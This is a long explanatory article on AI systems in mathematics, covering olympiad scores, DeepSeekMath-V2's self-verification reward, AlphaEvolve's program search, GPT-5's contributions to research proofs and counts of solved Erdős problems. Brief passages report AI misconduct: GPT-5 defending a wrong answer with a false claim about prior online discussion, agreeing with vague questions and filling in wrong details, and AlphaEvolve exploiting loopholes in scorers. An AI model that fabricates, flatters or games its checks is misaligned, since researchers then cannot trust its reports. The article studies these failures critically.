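ByteDance returned to these limits in December, when it described an improved system. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) acknowledges that the system could not yet make contributions comparable to those of human experts, and attributes this to what it calls a dependency issue. Olympiad problems are designed to be solvable without having read any particular paper, while research usually combines results from many papers. A Lean system would have to find the relevant papers, reason from them, and then formalize both the papers and any new results built on them. This obstacle is separate from the difficulty of any single proof, and it affects Lean systems more because a prose model can cite a theorem that nobody has formalized.

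### From gold to claims of full marks

The models available to the public were much weaker in the summer of 2025. In March, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had tested 11 leading models on the US national olympiad and found serious weaknesses in their proofs. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests before the problems can enter their training data, ran a similar test on the IMO. Gadgil (2025) reports in *AI for Mathematics* that MathArena's verdict in July was "Not Even Bronze". The best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 13 points, and bronze required 19. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after the contest, later scored 16.

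Even those scores depended on heavy selection. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) had each model write 32 proofs per problem and then judge them against one another in a knockout tournament. Two human experts graded the winning proof. One of them looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the tournament. None of the six models scored on Problem 6. Only one earned anything on Problem 2, the geometry problem that Seed-Geometry had solved in two seconds, and it averaged 0.3 points out of 7.

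A model that could judge proofs well might therefore gain a great deal without becoming much better at inventing them. Epoch AI mentions a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who claimed to have reached gold with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by organizing its attempts, without further training. Nobody had independently verified the claim when Epoch AI wrote.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes in detail how to train a model to judge its own proofs. The researchers started with 17,503 olympiad-style problems and had experts score a sample of a model's attempts. The experts gave a proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, which reads a proof without needing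 a reference solution, lists its faults and predicts its score.

A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while reporting an error that wasn't there, so Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score.

They then trained the model that writes the proofs. It has to follow each proof with a review of its own work and a score s′. If the verifier gives the proof a score of s, and the meta-verifier rates the review m on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

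0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

as long as the output has the required format. Suppose the proof is fundamentally flawed, so that s = 0. If the model admits this in an accurate review, s′ is 0, m is 1 and the reward is 0.24. If it claims the proof is perfect, s′ is 1 and the reward is 0. A correct proof with an accurate review earns the full 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits anything, and honesty still earns something when it cannot fix them.

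The method is also one answer to Tao's concern about human graders. As the proofs improved, Shao and colleagues collected many independent reviews of each proof and kept a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed the reported faults. This process entirely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with expert opinion.

On the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and reviews each of them 64 times. It selects the best 64, pairs each with eight of its reviews and writes a revised proof for every pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. It stops when a proof passes all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds. Experts judged that its final proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

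DeepSeek ran these tests months after solutions had become public, so they are weaker evidence than an entry in the contest itself. The hardest olympiad problems also remained difficult for the model. But DeepSeek published a way of providing feedback in prose, about which OpenAI and Google had said little. Since the verifier doesn't need a known answer, the method could in principle apply to open problems. The verifier may not remain accurate on unfamiliar research arguments, however, because the experts who trained it were grading contest proofs.

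By May 2026, MathArena was sending solutions to official contest juries. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition for undergraduates graded a set of solutions without knowing that a language model had written them. The organizers of the 2025 Putnam competition accepted six sets, which their graders knew came from language models. For the 2026 US olympiad, MathArena used panels of language models to help grade solutions, because a single model's judgement can be too biased for a fair comparison.

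Two Chinese companies claimed full marks on all six problems of the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) for its model dots-note-3.0. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a fixed time. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das reported the full 42 points for four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, but he ran that test himself. AI agents based on Claude did the grading, according to *Premieră mondială* (2026) in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul.

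Xiaohongshu says that the IMO's organizers graded its solutions, and Jurnalul reports both companies' scores as official. Dolinar confirmed Google's score a year earlier, but neither newspaper quotes an organizer confirming the new scores, so full marks remain the companies' own claim. Even a confirmed score would not settle whether the new models could have found the 2,112 tiles Matilda needs in Problem 6 of 2025, because that problem was exceptionally hard even for the IMO. Chen has given the same rating to only two other problems since 2000.

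## Research results credited to AI in 2025

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that searches for mathematical examples, found an optimal arrangement of tiles for Problem 6, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The arrangement appeared in a paper in November 2025, months after the answer had become public. A full solution also requires a proof that fewer tiles are impossible, which AlphaEvolve does not provide.

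In many of the research results credited to AI in 2025, a model supplied one part and people or other programs supplied the rest. The cases fall into four groups, depending on whether the AI found a construction, supplied a key step in a human proof, found an already published answer, or wrote a complete proof.

### Searching for constructions

Many open problems ask for an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao et al., 2025), a study of AlphaEvolve, includes one such problem, which is to connect 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links. An ordinary search program would start with a random network and keep making small changes that raise its score, until no small change could raise it further.

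AlphaEvolve searches among programs instead. A person first writes a scorer, which runs a program and rates the result with a number. A language model then writes variations on some of the best programs so far. The scorer ranks these, and the best go back to the language model for another round. This helps because the best networks can often be described by a short program, even when small changes to a network would never lead to them.

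Calling a language model takes much longer than testing a network, so most of the programs are themselves search methods. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. A program can test millions of candidates before the language model has to write another one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result of 2025 is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with complex entries in 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, but extra additions can replace some of them. For example, multiplying two complex numbers means working out ac − bd and ad + bc, which takes four multiplications if done directly. Three are enough, because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick that multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using it twice multiplies 4 by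 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49, one more than AlphaEvolve's method needs.

The saving grows with size because the method also works when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. Applying it at five levels to 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. In June, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), by other researchers, removed the need for complex numbers. A later version, in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), works in any number system that allows division by 2 and needs 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, such as additions.

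More often, AlphaEvolve rediscovered known results. Chen and Jiang report that it tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, matching the best known method for 38 and beating it for 14. It did worse on the other two. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics, some already solved. It rediscovered the best known construction for most and improved on it for several. They also describe the failures, which many announcements of AI results leave out.

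Some of the improvements were small. Take a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime number and lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the question is how few points it can have. AlphaEvolve found sets with at most

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, so the gain is tiny when p is large. Gemini Deep Think proved that a construction of this kind had the stated size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced number theory that AlphaProof could not handle, and people had to check it by hand.

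AlphaEvolve did much better with expert advice, and even a hint about the size of the answer could help. In a related problem on a q × q grid, it at first found only sets that left out some multiple of q log q points. The researchers then reran the experiment with the hint that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. They did not say how, but AlphaEvolve immediately made progress and eventually found such sets. On an open problem, usually nobody can provide such a hint.

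The scorer also had to be written carefully, because AlphaEvolve exploited any loophole in it. For instance, if a scorer tests whether a function is positive by checking only a finite number of points, a function that is negative between them can pass. Separate code can recheck the final answer. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does this for a bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size, recalculating everything in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

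Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve, and on one easy problem they beat the published bound for a few dollars in model fees. Running more searches in parallel produced results sooner but took more model calls in total. They conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had spent enough time looking for, and they think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. AlphaEvolve speeds up work that is limited by thought, but only on problems where someone can write a reliable scorer.

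### A key step in a human proof

In September 2025 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Freek Witteveen released a paper in which a key step came from GPT-5. The paper concerns QMA, a class of yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can check evidence that the answer is yes. In the usual description, Merlin sends Arthur a quantum state as evidence, and Arthur runs a computation on it to decide whether to accept. Arthur must accept at least one state with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is yes, and reject every state with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is no.

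Arthur can reduce these errors with a procedure called amplification. In June, Stacey Jeffery and Witteveen had shown how to make the chance of rejecting good evidence doubly exponentially small, roughly 1/2^(2^n) for a problem of size n. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no procedure that treats Arthur's computation as a black box could do better.

In their argument, Arthur has a device with a hidden angle θ and must decide whether θ is a "yes" angle or a "no" angle. A matrix E(θ) describes his check. Its N eigenvalues are numbers between 0 and 1, and the largest is the highest probability with which any state can convince him. This eigenvalue must stay very close to 1 for all the "yes" angles and drop to 1/3 or less for the "no" angles. The entries of the matrix are polynomials in sin θ and cos θ, and known results limit how abruptly such polynomials can change. But the largest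 eigenvalue is generally not a polynomial, so those results don't apply to it directly.

GPT-5 suggested studying a different quantity, the trace of an inverse matrix:

Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = 1/(1 − λ₁) + 1/(1 − λ₂) + … + 1/(1 − λ_N)

Here λ₁ to λ_N are the eigenvalues at the angle θ. The left side is a ratio of two polynomials in sin θ and cos θ, so it can change only so abruptly. The right side becomes huge whenever an eigenvalue is close to 1. For example, eigenvalues of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.999 give a sum of about 1,003, almost all of it from the last one. If the last one drops to 0.3, the sum falls to about 4. In general, an eigenvalue of 1 − δ makes the sum at least 1/δ, while eigenvalues of at most 1/3 keep it to at most 1.5N. If δ were too small, the sum would have to change faster than a ratio of polynomials can.

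Aaronson describes the conversation in his blog post *The QMA Singularity* (2025). GPT-5's first answer took five minutes and was wrong, and he told it why. It produced the formula within half an hour, after a few more rounds. He thought he and Witteveen could have solved the problem themselves in a week or two. Commenters pointed out that the formula was familiar in the study of random matrices, and that an earlier proof had used it for almost the same purpose. Aaronson agreed that it "should have" been obvious, but thought an AI able to fill such gaps would still speed up research a great deal.

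GPT-5's formula is no longer in the paper. A commenter, Phillip Harris, proposed the simpler determinant

det(I − E(θ)) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

This is an ordinary polynomial in sin θ and cos θ. It is at most δ when one eigenvalue is 1 − δ, and at least (2/3)^N when every eigenvalue is 1/3 or less. In the revised paper, Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen (2025), in *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA*, use it to show that

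δ ≥ (2/3)^N · e^(−16utN)

where t is the number of times Arthur uses the device and u is a constant. N doubles with every quantum bit in Merlin's evidence, so the right side is doubly exponentially small, as Jeffery and Witteveen's procedure requires. GPT-5 got the two researchers past an obstacle, and then a person found a better way around it.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes several more collaborations of this kind. Its 14 authors, half of whom worked at OpenAI, chose the cases themselves, so the paper provides examples and not a success rate. It does record many of GPT-5's mistakes.

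One case concerns a question by Erdős about sets of whole numbers up to N. For any a and b in the set, including a = b, ab + 1 must be divisible by a square larger than 1. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, which leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 25, form such a set. For example, 7 × 32 + 1 is 225, which is divisible by 5². This set contains about 4% of the numbers up to N, and Erdős asked whether any other such set could be larger. An argument on the website devoted to his problems had shown only that such a set could contain at most about 11% of the numbers.

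Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 Pro a suggestion based on another contributor's comment, and after 21 minutes it found a crucial idea. If the set contains a number b that doesn't fit the pattern, then 25 cannot divide ab + 1 for any a in the pattern. The square of another prime must divide it instead, which happens for at most about 37% of those a, so including b rules out most of the pattern. Sawhney and Sellke used this idea to prove that Erdős's example is the best possible when N is large enough. They describe GPT-5's step as "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

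Christian Coester of Oxford studies a problem in which a new region appears at every step, and a player has to move into it without knowing which regions will follow. The player tries to keep the distance travelled small compared with the shortest route possible in hindsight. Coester asked GPT-5 about one natural strategy, always moving to the point of the current region nearest to the start. From a single short prompt, GPT-5 constructed a case in which this strategy makes the player travel arbitrarily far, although a short route exists. Part of its justification was wrong, but Coester could replace that part with a one-line argument.

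Coester then looked for a limit on how well any strategy could do. Researchers already knew that in d dimensions the ratio between the two distances must be at least √d in the worst case. Coester's argument gave π/2 in the plane but had a technical gap, and GPT-5 found an elegant way to close it. GPT-5 also suggested dividing higher-dimensional space into separate planes and using the argument in each, which raises the limit by about 11% when d is even. It made errors in carrying out this plan, and its later attempts to improve the limit contained serious flaws.

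### Finding answers that already existed

In October 2025, several Erdős problems that GPT-5 was said to have solved turned out to have solutions in the literature already. Sawhney and Sellke give a more careful account in a paper by Bubeck and colleagues. They asked GPT-5 to search for a solution to every problem marked as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website, and it located published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten others. "Open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution without finding one. GPT-5 had therefore found papers that mathematicians had missed, rather than new solutions.

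Some of those papers would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search engine. One solution was in a paper that used different terminology and mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. Another was a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in a separate paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. In a third case, the paper answered a slightly different question, and GPT-5 added the short argument that connected it to Erdős's.

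Finding an old solution saves other people from working on a problem that is already solved. Sawhney spent time on such a problem as a graduate student before he found the answer in a paper vaguely titled "On a problem of P. Erdős". Unsuccessful searches are useful too, and Bloom, Tao and others began to post them on the website as evidence that a problem was probably still open. In these cases AI speeds up research by finding existing ideas, without needing to produce new ones.

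GPT-5 could also reproduce an existing proof without naming its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It first defended a wrong answer and falsely claimed that one of them had already asked the question online and received that answer. When they objected, it produced a correct and elegant proof of half the result, and they later found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier, using exactly the proof GPT-5 had given. GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper in response to a new query, but by then they already knew about it.

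### Complete proofs

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested in August whether GPT-5 Pro could improve a recent theorem about gradient descent, a standard way to find the lowest point of a function f. The method repeatedly moves downhill:

x_(k+1) = x_k − η∇f(x_k)

Here ∇f is the slope and η sets the size of the steps. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, the method works whenever η is less than 2/L, where L limits how quickly the slope can change. The theorem was about whether the improvement can grow from one step to the next. The first version of the paper showed that it never grows if η is at most 1/L and can grow if η is above 1.75/L, but left open what happens in between.

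Bubeck uploaded that version and asked for a better condition. After 17 minutes, GPT-5 Pro had a proof that 1.5/L is small enough. If D_k is the improvement at step k, and Δ_k is the difference between the slopes before and after that step, the proof combines standard inequalities to obtain

D_k − D_(k+1) ≥ (3/(2L) − η) · ‖Δ_k‖²

When η is at most 1.5/L, the right side is zero or positive, so the next improvement cannot be larger. Bubeck confirmed that the proof was correct and that the model had not searched the web. He estimated that most experts would have needed a few days. But the human researchers had posted a second version of their paper, with the best possible condition, 1.75/L, before GPT-5 produced its proof. OpenAI's internal models could derive 1.75/L from the question alone in a few hours. OpenAI therefore had at least some of the ability needed for research before outside mathematicians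 could use it.

Bubeck, Sellke and Steven Yin later obtained a new theorem about trees, which are connected networks without loops. A connected piece of a tree with five points can have three shapes. It can be a path, a star with four points around a centre, or a Y with one branch longer than the other two. If a tree contains P paths, S stars and Y pieces of the third shape, the theorem states that

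29Y − 42P − 144S ≤ 504

A tree therefore cannot contain many Ys without also containing many paths or stars. Bubeck and a colleague had posed the problem in 2013, and it was still open. GPT-5 first had to prove a similar inequality that people had already proved. It then used its own proof as a guide to prove the open one. People rejected a few incorrect attempts and edited the final text but supplied none of the mathematical ideas.

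This comes close to an autonomous result, although starting with the easier inequality may have helped. GPT-5 also worked within a set-up designed for mathematical research, which had failed on a few Erdős problems. The theorem settles a question that few people had worked on.

In other cases, the result depended on how people asked. The physicist Alex Lupsasca wanted the symmetries of an equation about rotating black holes, and GPT-5 Pro wrongly replied that there were none of interest. It found them only after he asked about a simpler version of the equation. Another physicist, Robert Scherrer, had spent about six months on an integral and solved it only for even values of a number n. GPT-5 Pro ran for several hours on his first request for the odd values without producing an answer. When he tried again with a reference to his earlier paper, the model derived the formula for large odd n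 in 40 minutes by a different method.

W. T. Gowers gave a more modest account of using GPT-5 in his research. It once produced a proof in 22 seconds that he thought saved him one to three hours, and it quickly found reasons why some of his ideas would fail. When his questions were vaguer, it tended to agree with him and fill in wrong details. He compared it to a knowledgeable research supervisor, but by the rule he applied to himself, it had not yet contributed enough to be a coauthor. As of November 2025, he did not expect a language model to have the main idea for solving a problem that was beyond the standard techniques of its field. Most of the year's evidence supported him. AI could save hours or weeks on parts of a project, but the few complete new proofs answered fairly specialized questions.

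## The Erdős problems and the share that AI could solve

Measuring a success rate requires a list of problems chosen in advance and a record of the failures. Most of the examples from 2025 had neither, because the people reporting them chose which cases to report. Thomas Bloom's online catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős is the closest thing mathematics has to such a list.

Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, started the catalogue in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which questions had been solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős had scattered his questions across papers and letters, and often offered a cash prize for a solution. Some questions were ambiguous, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. By August 2026 the catalogue contained 1,217 problems, of which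 652 were open.

### Open, or only neglected?

Tao warns that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" (The Decoder, *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*). Some are central to whole areas of mathematics, and others are close to trivial. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors noticing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

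A problem's age is evidence of difficulty only if mathematicians have tried and failed to solve it. A neglected problem may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody seriously worked on it. If an AI system solves such a problem, the result doesn't show that the system can do anything a specialist couldn't have done in an afternoon. The result may still be useful. Feng and colleagues point out that experts have limited time, so AI could speed up the parts of mathematics that get too little attention. This would be a modest kind of thought-bound acceleration.

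The catalogue's subject matter also favours AI. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. Erdős problems also make up a large part of the public evidence. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys open problems that people claim to have solved with AI, and 14 of its 50 selected entries are Erdős problems.

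### Problem 728

After GPT-5 found forgotten solutions to several of the problems in October 2025, many more people began trying AI on the catalogue. Two of them were Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had left university without a degree. In December they gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems. They noticed that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

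Their first apparent success was a solution to problem 333, which Barreto announced on Christmas morning. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Their next candidate was problem 728, which became the first Erdős problem that the website's users accepted as fully solved by AI alone. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof and how it came about.

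The problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

and asks how large the gap k = a + b − n can be. To exclude easy examples, a and b must both be smaller than n by some fixed proportion. The numbers a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10 satisfy the condition with a gap of 2, because 7! · 5! goes into 10! · 2! exactly 12 times. The AI proof shows that for any two multiples of log n, however large or close together, there are infinitely many examples with a gap between them.

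It looks for examples with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. Write C(x, y) for the number of ways to choose y things from x. The condition then becomes

C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m)

With k = 2, this holds for m = 5, because 21 divides 252. It fails for m = 4, because 15 does not divide 70. The obstacle is the prime 3, which divides 15 but not 70.

Kummer's theorem, a classical result, explains the difference. The number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. In base 3, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries, so 3 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70. In the same base, 5 is written 12, and 12 + 12 = 101 has two carries, so 3 divides C(10, 5) = 252 twice.

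The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries in several bases at once. In base p, a digit that is at least half of p always causes a carry, and between a third and a half of the digits of a typical number are that large. An m can fail for a given p only if it has unusually few large digits or if one of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail for at least one prime up to 2k. When M is large, not every value in the range fails, so at least one m works for all these primes, and larger primes never cause a problem.

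GPT-5.2 Pro produced the first argument in ordinary language, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, which Barreto announced on 4 January 2026. But the wording on the website was vague, and other users decided that he had solved only part of what Erdős meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. Its answer was yes, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. Some users thought a person had supplied a mathematical observation, but Barreto explained that this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched for the result as autonomous.

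Other people then did a good deal of work on it. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems supposedly solved by AI, searched the literature and found none for this one. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, used ChatGPT to turn that proof into readable mathematics and checked the text by hand.

The method was not very new. Carl Pomerance had studied similar questions in a 2015 paper, and on 11 January he told the website's users that he could probably get a comparable result by adapting his old argument. He planned to use a lemma identical to one in the AI proof, and soon wrote up his version. Barreto, who is also a coauthor of Feng's paper, stresses that the AI argument closely follows earlier human ones. Problem 728 shows that AI could apply a known method to an open question without help, which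 is a smaller achievement than inventing a method.

### What the public record counted

Tao had set up a community wiki on AI contributions to the Erdős problems to track such claims. At the end of January, Feng and colleagues counted eight problems that AI had fully solved on its own and three that it had partly solved.

Several of the eight overlap with one another or with older work. The solutions to problems 401 and 729, which followed within a week of the solution to 728, can be obtained by modifying its argument. Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The solution to problem 205 resembles a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn, a user of the website, had already posted there. Tao called problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Feng and colleagues include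 it in their eight but also list it among the results redundant with the literature. Tao thought the AI proof was rather different from earlier ones, so the result may be best described as a new proof of an old result.

In a January post, Tao wrote that fully autonomous solutions tended to be short and to use standard techniques. He said the more difficult and original solutions involved much more human work, with AI supplying a calculation, a key step or help with secondary tasks such as code and references.

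Failures were harder to count. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts on the problems, and The Decoder reports a success rate of one to two percent, mostly on easier problems. The database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, states that it marks a problem as "solved" when a model claims to have solved it, whether or not anyone has checked, so even this figure needs some caution.

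Many other attempts have not yet been confirmed or refuted. Tao wrote in August that the Erdős website contained dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, and that in a substantial number of cases no expert had volunteered to check the proof. Some of the people who submitted these proofs said they were not qualified to check them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that AI had written and checked papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human would ever read.

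The trade-off had weakened by the spring. Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about problem 1196, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes. Tao thought the proof revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes, and that this mattered well beyond the problem. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. Neither success shows how many other problems the same models had failed to solve.

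### Ten solutions, but out of how many?

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. Suppose also that each attempt cost $300 and produced an answer that takes an expert one day to check. The table shows what the announcement would mean if the model had tried 20 problems and if it had tried 1,000.

| | 20 problems tried | 1,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 1% |
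| Unannounced failures | 10 | 990 |
| Model cost per solution | $600 | $30,000 |
| Expert time per solution | 2 days | 100 days |

The announcement would look the same in both cases. In the first, a mathematician with a similar problem could reasonably expect the model to solve it about half the time. In the second, the experts would spend almost all their time on wrong answers and might have solved more problems by working on them directly.

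A low success rate can still be worthwhile. If the model has to write its proofs in Lean, the kernel rejects the failures and saves the experts most of their 100 days of checking. $30,000 might also be a good price for the solution to a famous problem. For thought-bound acceleration, the cost of each correct and useful solution matters more than the success rate, but nobody can calculate either without knowing about the failures.

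The number of attempts per problem matters too. A thousand attempts could mean one attempt on each of 1,000 problems or 50 on each of 20. Solving ten problems would mean solving 1% of them in the first case and 50% in the second.

### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

Feng and colleagues provide one of the few complete counts. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked open in Bloom's catalogue. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, and its own verifier rejected most of the answers before anyone read them. Mathematicians graded the rest. Most of them were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates for experts to examine more closely.

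| Stage | Number left | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed its verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new answers, full or partial | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new full solutions | 2 | 0.3% |

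Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though Aletheia's verifier had passed them. Another 50 were valid proofs of something Erdős had not meant to ask, and the unintended version was often trivial. Aletheia had not been told which definitions Bloom's website uses, so it frequently gave technical terms a different meaning. In other cases, the problem statement was wrong. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that Bloom had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts realized that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

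Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of them there, including the 1977 solution to problem 333, weeks before Barreto's announcement. It had apparently worked out the other three independently, although it might have absorbed the ideas during training, a danger Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". Searching for earlier solutions and checking what Erdős had meant took them longer than any other step. At one point they had counted nine new answers, but further checks reduced that to five. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so another may have turned out to be old.

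None of the five would have justified a research paper on its own, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The best was the solution to problem 1051, which people and AI later generalized in a paper. The 488 answers that Aletheia's verifier rejected could also include some correct proofs, since nobody reports having checked them.

According to Feng and colleagues, claims that AI accelerates science usually compare the time AI took on a successful task with the time a person would have needed. These comparisons leave out the hours people spend rejecting wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

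Lean catches wrong answers and subtle errors automatically, but people still have to search for earlier solutions and decide whether the formal statement is what Erdős meant. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team ran an agent that writes Lean proofs on all 353 Erdős statements in an open library, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Problem 741, for instance, depends on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third reading remains open.

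### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticized the use of his catalogue as a benchmark because its problems are so uneven. For FrontierMath Erdős, a test that Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, he selected the open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

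The test contains 68 conjectures from 65 problems, all written in Lean. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and that the model has not changed the statement.

Epoch AI tested five models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, problem 1, during this run, but this cost $405. Epoch AI did not count that result because it had underestimated Astra's prices and accidentally let the model spend too much.

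Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The results depend heavily on which attempts count.

| What counts | Conjectures solved | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt within $300 | 2 | 3% |
| Each of the other four models, on the same terms | 0 | 0% |
| Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% |

The official run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. But Astra also completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them.

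Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open questions, dating from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as anyone likes.

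Problem 548 is the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. A tree is a connected network without loops. For k = 3, the only tree is a point linked to two others, and any network with more than n/2 links must contain one.

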